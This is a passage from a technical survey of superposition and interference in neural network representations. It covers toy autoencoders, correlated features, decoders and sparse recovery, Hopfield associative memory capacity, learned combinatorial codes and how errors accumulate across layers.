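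This trend alone can't show whether language models pack their features to reduce interference. Comparing the variance of the overlaps with a random baseline could show this, but the paper makes that comparison only for the toy models. Treating tokens as features is also a simplification, since a language model represents many properties that don't correspond to single tokens.

### Why irregular weights can remain after training

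Longer training on more data may not turn irregular weights into regular ones, even when the data treat all features alike. An example from statistical physics suggests why. Imagine three magnets at the corners of a triangle, each pointing up or down, where each pair has lower energy if its members point in opposite directions. At most two of the three pairs can do so, and physicists call such a system frustrated. On a large triangular grid, an enormous number of arrangements tie for the lowest energy, and most of them look disordered.

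Superposition creates a similar conflict. On inputs with one active feature, the best overlap for any pair of features is zero or negative, but no set of more than 2m directions in m dimensions can give every pair such an overlap. Some pairs must therefore interfere, and there are many ways to choose them. Training settles on one of these arrangements, and each direction adjusts to its neighbors. Because the neighbors differ from feature to feature, the exact weights differ too. Unlimited data wouldn't remove this variation, because it doesn't come from having a limited sample.

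Some of the behavior that Elhage and colleagues saw during training fits this picture. In a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs, features jumped between values of D_i and swapped places along the way, and the loss dropped suddenly when they did. The difficulty of moving between the pentagon and the two pairs also suggests that training can get stuck in one of several good arrangements.

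Frustrated systems can still have regular solutions. The pentagon and the Persian rug are both regular, even though the pentagon's features can't all avoid positive overlaps. Frustration explains why many arrangements can have a similar loss, but training will usually find an irregular one only if irregular arrangements greatly outnumber regular ones or are easier to reach. That seems likely in large networks, though the argument from frustration alone doesn't prove it. A subtle pattern could also give some of these arrangements a slightly lower loss.

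### When exact packing has the lower loss

The best arrangement depends on the number of features per dimension and how rare the features are. The table compares two arrangements at a density of 0.001. One puts 2m features in antipodal pairs and drops the rest. The other represents all features evenly, with Gaussian interference at the lowest possible σ. The calculation for the even arrangement uses a = 1 and b = −2.5σ, which are reasonable but not optimal values.

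| Features per dimension | Loss per feature, antipodal pairs | Loss per feature, even arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000017 | 0.0000028 |
| 10 | 0.00027 | 0.000025 |

At two features per dimension, the interference has the same variance in both arrangements, but the loss is about 17 times lower for the pairs. The pairs cause errors only when both partners are active, whereas Gaussian interference affects every readout on every input. Better values of a and b would narrow the gap but not close it. For rare features, the error on active features alone gives the even arrangement a loss of at least about p²/3 per feature, which is twice the total loss for pairs.

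A large network that only matches the Persian rug at this ratio has therefore missed a better solution. This doesn't contradict Cowsik and colleagues, who claim that the trained networks are optimal among statistically uniform ones with Gaussian interference. To find the better solution, training would have to sort thousands of interchangeable features into pairs, and it may not be able to do that.

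At ten features per dimension, the pairs leave out 80 percent of the features, and their loss is about ten times that of the even arrangement. At this density, the even arrangement has the lower loss once there are about 1 percent more features than the pairs can hold. When features are more common, exact packing remains better up to a larger number of features, because the variance of the Gaussian interference grows in proportion to p. This is consistent with the 400-feature networks of Elhage and colleagues, which used antipodal pairs over a wide range of densities and left out most features.

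The average number of active features determines which properties of the overlaps matter. When usually only one feature is active, each overlap causes interference separately, and training can lower the loss by shrinking the largest positive overlaps. When many are active, their contributions add up to nearly Gaussian interference, and once the total overlap is as low as it can be, changing the pattern of overlaps doesn't lower the loss further.

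## Can correlated features make interference useful?

When features tend to occur together, interference between them can reduce a network's error. The toy models in the previous section mostly had independent features, where one feature being active doesn't change the probability that another is, so interference is harmless at best. Real features are often correlated, like "December" and "Christmas" in the first section, and some leakage from one into the other's readout may then help. But Shi and colleagues point out that features that often occur together may support each other or may need separate directions, depending on the data and the training objective.

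### Interference that matches the signal

Prieto and colleagues start from a linear autoencoder, which is the toy model without its ReLU. Its output is WᵀWf + b, where f is the list of feature values. By a classical result, the loss is lowest when WᵀW is the orthogonal projection onto the top m principal components of the data. These are the m perpendicular directions in the d-dimensional space of feature values along which the data vary most. With the best bias, the network operates on each feature's deviation from its average, so f_i stands for that deviation in the next two formulas.

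Write I_i for the interference on feature i and ε_i for the error that remains after the projection. The output is signal plus interference, and it is also the true value minus the error:

|w_i|² f_i + I_i = f_i − ε_i.

Rearranging gives

I_i = (1 − |w_i|²) f_i − ε_i.

If the data have rank at most m, they vary only within an m-dimensional subspace. The projection then leaves them unchanged, so ε_i is zero. The interference is exactly (1 − |w_i|²) f_i, which is proportional to the signal, and the two sum to f_i.

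Suppose two features share one dimension and always have the same value. The best linear network gives both the direction 1/√2, so their squared lengths and their overlap are all ½, and both readouts are ½f_1 + ½f_2. When both features have value 1, each readout gets ½ from its own feature and ½ from the other, for the correct total of 1. In the triangle of the first section, two features that always occurred together halved each other's readouts because their overlap was negative.

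This saves space only because the data are redundant. Two features that always have equal values can be stored as one number in one dimension. Prieto and colleagues call this *linear superposition* because a linear readout can recover more features than there are dimensions, but the network still stores at most m independent quantities.

Real data are seldom exactly low-rank. A few principal components often capture most of the variance, and ε_i contains the rest, which can produce false readings of inactive features. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress many of these false readings, so a network can use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

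### Why weight decay favors projection

Weight decay is a common training technique that pulls all weights toward zero, so it favors solutions with small weights. The usual measure of the weights' size here is the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature directions.

A network that relies on a ReLU to filter interference needs each represented feature to have a squared length of about 1, because the feature's own signal must supply its whole value. The squared lengths of d represented features therefore add up to about d. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to exactly m, because they are the diagonal entries of WᵀW and a projection's diagonal sums to its rank. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for the ReLU network and 200 for the projection.

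The comparison assumes that the filtering network represents every feature. If it represented only 2m features in antipodal pairs, its total would be 2m, just twice the projection's. The argument is therefore strongest when there are many more features than dimensions and the data's correlations let a projection recover most of the features. Prieto and colleagues don't give a full mathematical account of when each mechanism works better.

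### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues generated data with 12 features, one for each month, to watch a network move from one mechanism to the other. For each input, they picked a point on a circle and made each month active with a probability that fell with its distance from that point. With their default settings, about four months are active at once, and two opposite months are active together on only about 0.5 percent of inputs. If the months were independent and equally frequent, that figure would be about 13 percent.

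At each width m from 2 to 12, one autoencoder was trained with a ReLU and one without. The one without a ReLU learned to project onto the top m principal components. At width 2, this projection places the months in order around a circle. Each month's direction has a squared length of only 1/6, so an active month supplies a sixth of the response needed to reconstruct it, and other active months must supply the rest.

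With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned roughly the same circular arrangement. With six to ten dimensions, it learned antipodal pairs instead. With 12, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others, so the circle no longer appeared in the weights.

The switch happens at six dimensions because that is the smallest number that can hold 12 features as mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs. Once the pairs fit, the network can keep errors rare by pairing months that seldom occur together, and the learned pairs were indeed anti-correlated. Correlations still shaped the arrangement after the switch, but they determined which features could share a dimension harmlessly instead of which could help each other.

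### Words from Wikipedia

To get more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature is one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words such as prepositions. An input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a word's value is 1 if it appears anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. This gave 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. Because the features are words, their true values are known, unlike those of features inside a language model.

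With 200 dimensions, the word directions from a ReLU autoencoder formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about squared lengths predicts. The evidence for clusters comes mainly from two-dimensional plots, which can exaggerate grouping, but three plotting methods gave similar results.

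Words that the network reconstructed poorly also clustered by meaning, so the clusters don't show that the network represents these words well. The network had placed the poorly reconstructed words near related ones without keeping enough information to tell them apart reliably.

A better test of whether interference helps is to compare how well the network reconstructs a word in real passages with how well it does when that word is the only one active. Better reconstruction in passages would show that interference can help. The network barely reconstructed "Beatles" on its own, but it explained more than half of the word's variance across validation passages. On 81 percent of the passages that contained "Beatles", the other words brought its output closer to 1. The output for "Christmas" was only about 0.2 on its own, and context improved it on 81 percent of its passages too.

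The negative bias explains the weak outputs for isolated words. Passages about the Beatles contain many related words even when the name is absent, and these related words raise the readout for the name. The bias cancels that increase to prevent a false reading. It also applies when the name does appear, so the output is strong only when the context also raises the readout.

The evidence from the months was less direct. Their directions formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and the correlations between the months in the data had the same cyclic pattern. A linear readout recovered 98 percent of their variance, and no two months were exactly perpendicular. They therefore meet the paper's definition of linear superposition, but features with nearly perpendicular directions could meet it too, because any nonzero overlap counts.

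That caveat also applies to a count over the whole vocabulary. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed the linear test at a threshold of 0.5, and another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear readout. The frequent words may pass because correlated words help them, or because the network gives them directions that they barely share with other words. As the networks became wider, the months moved toward perpendicular directions, while the rarer Roman numerals kept their ordered structure for longer.

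### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain the circle mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They studied word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from how often pairs of words occur near each other. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so January and February occur together about as often as June and July. The principal components of data with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest sine and cosine waves are the strongest, and plotting the months along that pair gives a circle. The researchers also found matching geometry inside large language models.

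The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The information came from other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months account for only 144 of the 625 million entries in the table of word pairs, so deleting those entries barely changes the table's strongest components.

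This affects whether interference has a short description. If the time of year influences how often many words occur, that one variable predicts many overlaps, so describing them doesn't require a separate fact about each pair of words.

### Geometry that doesn't come from correlations

Similar shapes can arise from uncorrelated inputs, so Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", and a linear classifier can detect it. A *value-coding* feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, and a linear map can recover it.

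A network learned to classify the direction from one US city to another as one of eight compass directions. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations for the network to exploit. A linear map could still read the cities' coordinates from their learned vectors, including the coordinates of held-out cities. When the researchers kept only the directions in the vectors that encoded coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. Removing just those directions reduced it to 22 percent. A network trained on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, gave similar results with sines and cosines in place of coordinates.

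Nearby cities such as Denver and Boulder have similar vectors because the network stores two coordinates, and their values are similar for both cities. Calling this overlap interference would be misleading, because the network isn't adding up separate "Denver" and "Boulder" features. To distinguish this case from interference between separate features, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the shape formed by the vectors matches the pattern in which the features occur together. This check may be hard to apply in a language model, which could represent both whether a month is present and where it falls in the year.

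### Weighting overlap by how often features fire together

An overlap between two directions adds nothing to the activation vector's length unless both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account. Their *effective interference* between features i and j is the product of three factors:

- the overlap w_i·w_j
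- the share of inputs on which both features are active
- the average of f_i f_j on those inputs

The measure is zero if the features never occur together, however much their directions overlap. Because its factors are available separately, one can also distinguish a frequent weak interaction from a rare strong one.

The formula comes from the average squared length of the activation vector, which equals the sum of the features' individual contributions plus the effective interference of every ordered pair. Positive interference terms make the vector longer, and Costa and Tolooshams call them constructive. They note that a positive term doesn't imply a lower error, so they use "constructive" in a weaker sense than Prieto and colleagues do.

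The measure also misses errors on inactive features. Suppose two features never occur together and their directions have an overlap of ½. Their effective interference is zero, but whenever one is active with value 1, the tied readout of the other is ½ instead of 0. Because this reading is positive, a ReLU alone can't remove it. Zero effective interference therefore means that the overlap doesn't affect the vector's average squared length, but the features may still be read inaccurately.

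Costa and Tolooshams applied the measure to sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and rebuild a network's activations from a few of them at a time. They used 16,384 learned features, with 40 active at once, on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the total squared overlap rose while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak, as overlap shifted to pairs of features that rarely fired together.

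The result depended on the autoencoder's design. When it used the same unit-length directions for reading and writing, with no bias, feature pairs that often fired together became nearly perpendicular. With separate reading and writing directions, many such pairs kept a positive overlap. In this second design, positive and negative interactions together amounted to 40 to 50 percent of the squared length of the reconstructed activations, and to 15 to 25 percent after they partly canceled. These figures describe the features sparse autoencoders find, which may not be the features Pythia uses.

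### Which features share a subspace?

Effective interference describes one pair of features at a time. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of features that share part of activation space. It uses the *frame operator* F = WWᵀ, which is m × m, whereas the Gram matrix WᵀW is d × d. Relabeling the features reorders the rows and columns of the Gram matrix but leaves F unchanged.

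The example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The frame operator F multiplies any vector in the plane by 3/2 and any vector along the axis by 2. The plane and the axis are its eigenspaces, meaning subspaces in which it only rescales vectors. Different eigenspaces of F are perpendicular, so features that lie wholly in different eigenspaces can't overlap. One can therefore use the eigenspaces to separate the two games without comparing pairs of features.

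Ivanov and colleagues prove that this separation is complete, with every feature in a single eigenspace, if the features' D_i values add up to the number of dimensions that W uses. As in the previous section, D_i is the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself. The features in each eigenspace then also form a tight frame there, so they reach the Welch bound if their lengths are equal. In 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features each, the sum came close to this limit, but in the networks with the rarest features, some features were spread over several eigenspaces. The researchers haven't tested the condition in language models.

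This method can't distinguish groups with the same eigenvalue. Two perpendicular triangles both have the eigenvalue 3/2, so they appear as one four-dimensional eigenspace. The ideal linear solution of Prieto and colleagues is an extreme case. When WᵀW is a projection of rank m, WWᵀ is the identity, so all the features fall into a single eigenspace, whatever clusters or circles they form.

Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish structural interference, where features share space because they are related, from incidental interference, where unrelated features share it to save room. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the features behave across inputs, and the frame operator contains no information about the data. For example, three independent features can form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors.

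### When the correlations change

Helpful interference depends on the correlations in the training data, and it causes errors on inputs with different correlations, as Prieto and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The example of two features in one dimension shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose two features are each active, with value 1, on 10 percent of training inputs. They are active together on 9 percent of inputs, and each is active alone on 1 percent. The best linear network again gives both features the same direction, with readouts of ½f_1 + ½f_2. When both features are active, the readouts are correct. When only one is active, both readouts are ½, though they should be 1 for the active feature and 0 for the inactive one. No decoder can do better than guess which feature is active, because either one alone produces the same activation.

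Now suppose the features become independent. Each is still active on 10 percent of inputs, but they are active together on only 1 percent, and each is active alone on 9 percent. When feature 1 is active, its average readout falls from 0.95 to 0.55. False readings of ½ on each feature become nine times as common.

The table gives the average squared error, summed over both features, for three fixed networks. The network with opposite directions applies a ReLU after its tied readouts. The network that drops a feature always outputs that feature's average, 0.1.

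| How often both are active | Same direction | Opposite directions | Drop one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (training) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |

During training, having the two features share a direction is by far the best choice. If the features later become independent, sharing is no better than dropping one of them, and if they never occur together, it is slightly worse. Opposite directions would then work far better, but the weights were fixed when the correlation was strong. Monitoring how often each feature is active wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither frequency has changed.

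The general rule follows from Shi and colleagues' formula for the error of a linear readout, which depends on both the weights and the covariance of the features. For a projection, the average error is the variance outside the subspace the network kept. Training discards the directions with the least variance, and in the example the discarded direction is the difference between the two features. If a shift moves variance into a discarded direction, all of that variance becomes error.

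With a pure projection, the total squared error on any input can't exceed the error from ignoring the input and outputting every feature's average, because a projection never makes a vector longer. Tied readouts of unit-length random directions can exceed this limit. With ten features per dimension, their total squared error before any ReLU is typically about ten times the squared length of the input.

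In the Wikipedia experiments, the test with a single active word comes closest to a distribution shift. When "Christmas" appeared without the words that usually accompany it, its output was 0.2 instead of 1. Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle after their co-occurrences were deleted, but the deletion was made before the embeddings were computed. This result shows that many seasonal words carry the same information, so losing a few may do little harm. That redundancy doesn't protect a trained network from an input that lacks all of the familiar context.

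## How much interference can a readout remove?

With the feature directions fixed, the interference that remains depends on the decoder. Four decoders can receive the same activation vector h and use different amounts of information about it:

- A tied readout uses only the feature's own direction, w_i.
- The best untied linear readout, which least squares finds, takes all the directions into account but applies the same weights to every input.
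- A thresholded readout passes each linear readout through a function such as a ReLU. It relies on most features being zero and, with a ReLU, on none being negative.
- Sparse recovery searches, separately for each input, for a small set of active features that together produce h.

### What a linear readout can cancel

A linear readout can cancel all interference if the directions are linearly independent, which requires d to be no larger than m. For example, the directions w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (½, √3/2) are 60 degrees apart, and the tied readout of feature 1 is f_1 + ½f_2. The vector v_1 = (1, −1/√3) is perpendicular to w_2 and has an inner product of 1 with w_1, so v_1·h is exactly f_1. But v_1 has length 1.15, so it can amplify noise in h by 15 percent. If w_1 and w_2 were 6 degrees apart, its length would be 9.6.

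A readout cannot remove all interference when there are more features (d) than dimensions (m). A perfect readout would make the table of responses v_i·w_j equal to the d × d identity matrix, which has rank d, but the table's rank is at most m. At least d − m independent combinations of feature values leave h unchanged, so no readout of h can detect them, and these combinations vary if the features vary independently.

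Shi and colleagues assume uncorrelated features with mean zero and variance σ², and no other noise in h. They calculate that the squared error of any linear readout, summed over features, is at least σ²(d − m). The total variance is σ²d, so a linear readout can explain at most a share m/d of it. With ten features per dimension, that limit is 10 percent, averaged across features.

A linear probe, a linear readout trained to detect a property, can score badly on a feature that the layer represents well. Suppose two independent features, each 0 or 1, point in opposite directions along one dimension. The best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the probability that each feature is active. At p = 0.05, this is about 95 percent.

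### Checking the factor of d/m

For unit directions that form a tight frame, Shi and colleagues report that the tied readout's error is d/m times that of the best untied readout. The Gram matrix of a tight frame is d/m times an orthogonal projection onto an m-dimensional subspace of feature values. The tied readout therefore makes the part of f inside the subspace d/m times too large and loses the part outside it. Adding up the two kinds of error gives

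σ²[m(d/m − 1)² + (d − m)] = σ²d(d − m)/m.

The best untied readout applies the projection without the extra factor, so its only error is the part the projection loses, σ²(d − m). The tied error is d/m times as large. The survey gives the same ratio, although one line leaves out a factor of d in the tied error.

The same calculation shows that the improvement comes entirely from rescaling. Multiplying every output of the tied readout by m/d gives the best untied readout. This shrinks signal and interference by the same factor, so active features are no easier to distinguish from the interference.

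Suppose 10,000 features are arranged as a tight frame in 1,000 dimensions, and each feature equals 1 on 0.2 percent of inputs, so that 20 are active on average. With the best constant added to each output, the total squared error is about 180 for the tied readout and 18 for the best untied one. Always outputting each feature's average, without using h, would give an error of 20. Although the tied readout's squared error is nine times that baseline, a suitably scaled threshold would select the same features from both linear readouts.

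Random directions behave almost the same way. In this example, their tied error would be about 11 times the lowest untied error, and dividing the tied readouts by 11 would bring the error within about 1 percent of that minimum. Borobia and colleagues calculated readouts that had to preserve each feature's own value, which rules out this rescaling. An untied readout can improve on rescaling when the directions are unevenly spread, or when the features are correlated or differ in variance.

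### The triangle with four decoders

The triangle from the first section has three features in two dimensions, so the predicted ratio is 3/2. The table gives the squared error summed over the three features.

| Feature values | Tied | Best untied | Tied with ReLU | Sparse recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

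The first row has the predicted ratio of 3/2, but the second doesn't, because the result holds on average over uncorrelated features with mean zero. Averaging the second row with the input 1, −1, 0, where the two linear errors are 0.5 and 0, restores the ratio.

The best untied readout returns each feature's value minus the average of all three. For the input 1, 0, 0, it gives ⅔, −⅓ and −⅓. Only the average is missing from h, because adding the same amount to every feature leaves h unchanged.

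Sparse recovery supplies the missing average by assuming that, of all the nonnegative feature values that could have produced h, the true ones have the smallest sum. The values it chooses always include at least one zero. The subtraction rule from the first section gives the same solution, which is correct whenever at least one feature is inactive. In the last row, every feature is active, so every decoder fails.

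### How sparse recovery removes interference

A threshold applied to each readout separately can remove interference from the readouts of inactive features but not from those of active ones. Sparse recovery can remove it from both because it estimates all the features together. Suppose we knew which 20 of the 10,000 features were active. Twenty random directions in 1,000 dimensions are linearly independent, so least squares on those 20 would give the features' exact values, as it did for the two directions at 60 degrees.

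That readout is linear, but it works for only one set of active features, and there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible sets of 20. A fixed linear readout has to use the same weights for all of them. Sparse recovery has to identify the active set from h.

One way to do this is basis pursuit, which chooses the feature values with the smallest total absolute value among all those that produce h. Shi and colleagues review results showing that it exactly recovers every input with k active features if the directions satisfy a *restricted isometry* condition. Roughly, the directions in any small group must be close enough to perpendicular that h has almost the same length as the list of feature values. Suitable random directions satisfy the condition when m is at least a constant times k ln(d/k). In the example, k ln(d/k) is about 124, so 1,000 dimensions are enough if the constant is below 8.

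Guarantees based only on coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions, are weaker. When d is much larger than m, even the best arrangement of directions gives a guarantee only for k up to about √m, or 32 in the example. Guarantees based on restricted isometry can cover more active features, but this property is hard to verify for a given set of directions.

An ordinary network layer can't run basis pursuit in one step. It takes linear combinations of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinearity to each, which makes it a thresholded readout. Sparse recovery therefore indicates how much information h contains, but the next layer may be able to use much less of it.

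### Crosstalk in associative memories

In the 1980s, physicists analyzed both random and canceled interference in associative memories, which store patterns and retrieve a whole pattern from an incomplete or corrupted copy. In the Hopfield model, each of N neurons has the state +1 or −1 and repeatedly updates it to the sign of a weighted sum of the others' states. The N neurons correspond to the m dimensions of a layer, and the p stored patterns to the d feature directions. Only one pattern is meant to be active at a time.

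The simplest way to store the patterns is the Hebbian rule, which sets the weight between neurons i and j to

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ,

where ξ_i^μ is the state of neuron i in pattern μ. When the network is in pattern 1, the input to neuron i is approximately

ξ_i^1 + (1/N) Σ_{μ≠1} ξ_i^μ (ξ^μ·ξ^1).

The first term is the signal, and the second is crosstalk from the other patterns, weighted by their overlaps with pattern 1, as in a tied readout. For random patterns, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about √(p/N).

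In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) treated the crosstalk as Gaussian noise and calculated its size in the limit of large N. Without other noise, the network has stable states close to the stored patterns as long as p is below about 0.138N. At that limit, about 1.5 percent of the neurons in these states are wrong, and above it the states disappear abruptly. The calculation assumed a symmetry that fails at very low noise, so the true limit may be slightly higher.

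Crosstalk here grows with the errors it causes, so it isn't just a fixed amount of independent noise. At p = 0.138N, one update from a perfect pattern would flip only about 0.4 percent of the neurons. Those errors change the overlaps with the other patterns, which adds crosstalk and causes more errors until the state settles.

Retrieving patterns without any wrong neurons requires storing fewer of them. Amit and colleagues derive an average of N√(α/2π) exp(−1/2α) wrong neurons, where α = p/N. This number approaches zero in large networks only if p stays below N/(2 ln N). With 1,000 neurons, the limit is 72 patterns instead of 138. *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) gives the same limit for recovering most patterns exactly from corrupted copies, and half that limit if every pattern must be recoverable.

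A different choice of weights can cancel the crosstalk between stored patterns. *Associative recall of memory without errors* (1987) analyzes a network whose weights, set by the pseudo-inverse rule, project its state onto the subspace that the patterns span. The network can recall any set of linearly independent patterns without error, up to p = N, the same limit that rank places on linear readouts.

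Near this limit, however, the network loses its ability to correct errors. In simulations with up to 400 neurons, the average distance from which the network could return to a stored pattern fell toward zero as p approached N.

A short calculation for random patterns shows why. If no neuron receives input from itself, each neuron's input in a perfect stored pattern is 1 − α times its correct state, and its squared weights add up to α(1 − α). As α approaches 1, the signal therefore shrinks faster than the noise from wrong neurons. Suppose 10 percent of the neurons start in the wrong state. After one update, about 0.003 percent are wrong at α = 0.1, 9 percent at α = 0.5 and 33 percent at α = 0.9. The update therefore makes the corrupted pattern worse at α = 0.9, even though a perfect pattern is still stable at that load.

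The physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated the maximum number of patterns that any choice of weights could store. For random patterns, this maximum is 2N in the limit of large N, when the weights can be any real numbers with a fixed sum of squares and need not be symmetric (Mézard, 1989, *The space of interactions in neural networks*). It exceeds the pseudo-inverse limit because each neuron needs only the correct sign, not an exact value. Gardner (1987) also found that the maximum increases when the patterns are correlated.

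| Weights | Largest p | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | 0.138N | Random patterns, about 1.5 percent of neurons wrong |
| Hebbian, exact recall | N/(2 ln N) | Random patterns, most patterns recalled |
| Pseudo-inverse | N | Linearly independent patterns, no errors |
| Best possible | 2N | Random patterns, real-valued weights, no errors |

All four limits are for large N. The last two count patterns that are stable once the network is in them, but the network may not be able to recover them from corrupted copies. Mézard describes a pattern's stability as the margin by which a neuron's input has the correct sign. Larger margins let the network recover a pattern from more corrupted starting points, but requiring them reduces the number of patterns the network can store.

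### What "error-correcting" should mean

Komlos and Paturi (1988) separate storage from correction in the same way. They treat a memory's stable states as the stored information, and the tendency of nearby states to move toward those stable states as the ability to recall it from distorted input.

A readout from a neural network is *error-correcting* for given sets of inputs and corruptions if it returns the right value, within a stated tolerance, for every input under every corruption. A low average error isn't enough, because the readout can still fail completely on a few inputs.

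Adding an error e to h changes a linear readout by v_i·e, so the readout meets this definition with a tolerance of zero only if e is perpendicular to v_i. To remove other errors, the readout needs a range over which its output stays constant. A ReLU with a negative bias has such a range for inactive features, but it passes on errors in active features at full strength. If features are always 0 or 1, a step function that outputs 1 above ½ and 0 otherwise can correct errors in both active and inactive features.

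Suppose k features are active and the feature directions have unit length and coherence μ. Interference on a tied readout is then at most kμ, and an error e adds at most its length, |e|. The step function is therefore correct for every such input whenever kμ + |e| < ½. For the 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.19, so this argument guarantees correction for at most two active features, and with two, only for errors up to about 0.12.

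In the triangle, interference from a single active feature is negative, so the step function corrects every error shorter than ½ when at most one feature is active. When two features are active, their readouts are both exactly ½, and the step function misses both even without any corruption.

*Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* used gradient descent on a convex objective to find weights that store an exponential number of patterns and serve as error-correcting codes. This is consistent with Gardner's limit of 2N, which applies to random patterns.

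### Codes that small networks learn

A network can also gain some protection from interference by spreading each feature over several neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies codes of this kind in networks that compute logical formulas from inputs that are either true (1) or false (0).

Adler and Shavit had earlier constructed such codes by hand. To compute "x_3 and x_6", they choose a small set of neurons as the code for that pair and connect both inputs to each neuron with weight 1. Each neuron computes ReLU(x_3 + x_6 − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are true. Codes for different pairs can share neurons, which causes interference, but Adler and Shavit proved that suitable random codes keep it low enough to avoid false detections.

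The extra neurons can make such a code error-correcting. Suppose a code has six neurons, and at most two of them turn on when the pair is false. A readout that requires at least four active neurons will still be correct if any two of the six fail. The codes and threshold are chosen by hand, so this doesn't show that training would find them.

To see whether training finds similar codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It learned a formula that is true when both inputs are true in at least one of eight specified pairs. The two inputs in each pair had nearly identical weights to the hidden neurons with positive output weights. For example, x_3 and x_11 had positive weights to the same six neurons.

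The network also learned to cancel crosstalk. The codes for x_3 and x_4, which belong to different pairs, share two neurons, so setting both inputs to true produces some false evidence that the formula is true. Another hidden neuron responds to x_3 and x_4 together and offsets this evidence with its negative output weight. This neuron responds much less to the correct pair, x_3 and x_11, because its weights from those inputs have opposite signs.

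Adler and colleagues could recover the formula from these codes in the weights. For each input, they found the other input whose absolute weights correlated most strongly with its own. Once the networks had enough training data to perform well, this method nearly always identified every pair correctly. The interference in these networks therefore had a short description, even though the formulas were random.

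The pairs didn't need to share neurons, since there were eight pairs and 16 hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest, but haven't proved, that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than codes with separate neurons.

The larger experiments used 32 inputs, hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and formulas with 2 to 64 clauses, each requiring four inputs to be true. With 64 hidden neurons and four clauses, about 14 neurons per clause had a positive output weight and positive weights from all four of the clause's inputs. Random signs would give about two, so training produced the codes.

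Errors began to increase when the number of clauses reached roughly the number of hidden neurons. By then, each clause had fewer than about two coding neurons on average. Adler and colleagues explain this by estimating how many codes fit. With 32 hidden neurons, about 16 have positive output weights, and each of those has about 16 positive input weights, enough for four clauses of four inputs each. This allows 64 codes, or two for each of 32 clauses, which matches the trained networks.

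The estimate isn't a strict limit, because clauses can share inputs, so one positive weight can serve several clauses. Random signs give an average of one coding neuron per clause at this size, however many clauses there are, which would exceed the supposed maximum above 64 clauses. The decline in coding neurons still coincides with the rise in errors, but the packing argument doesn't prove that the decline causes the errors.

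Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these larger networks don't really achieve superposition, since errors appear at about the point where features begin to outnumber neurons. They argue that spreading a signal over several neurons makes it tolerant to noise. Their experiments show that training can produce the redundant codes this would need and can cancel crosstalk. But they measured accuracy on intact inputs, without corrupting the hidden activations, so the experiments don't show how large an error the learned codes can correct.

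## Does interference build up from layer to layer?

Interference that a readout doesn't remove becomes an error in the next layer's input. Suppose a layer reads feature values from its activations, computes new values and writes them along feature directions for the next layer. If an inactive feature reads as 0.1 and nothing corrects it, the layer writes 0.1 of that feature into its output. The next layer receives this error and adds its own interference.

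How fast the total grows depends on how the errors are related. Suppose each layer adds an error of typical size ε to a readout and passes earlier errors on unchanged. If the errors are independent, their variances add, and after L layers the total is typically ε√L. If they always have the same sign, the total is εL. If every layer resets values near 0 to exactly 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1, the error stays at ε until one error is large enough to cross the threshold between them. For ε = 0.1 and a signal of 1, the totals are:

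| Layers | Independent errors | Aligned errors | Reset at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Aligned errors reach a threshold of ½ after 5 layers, while independent ones typically take 25. A proof that assumes nothing about how the errors are related has to allow for the aligned case.

### Superposition can amplify errors

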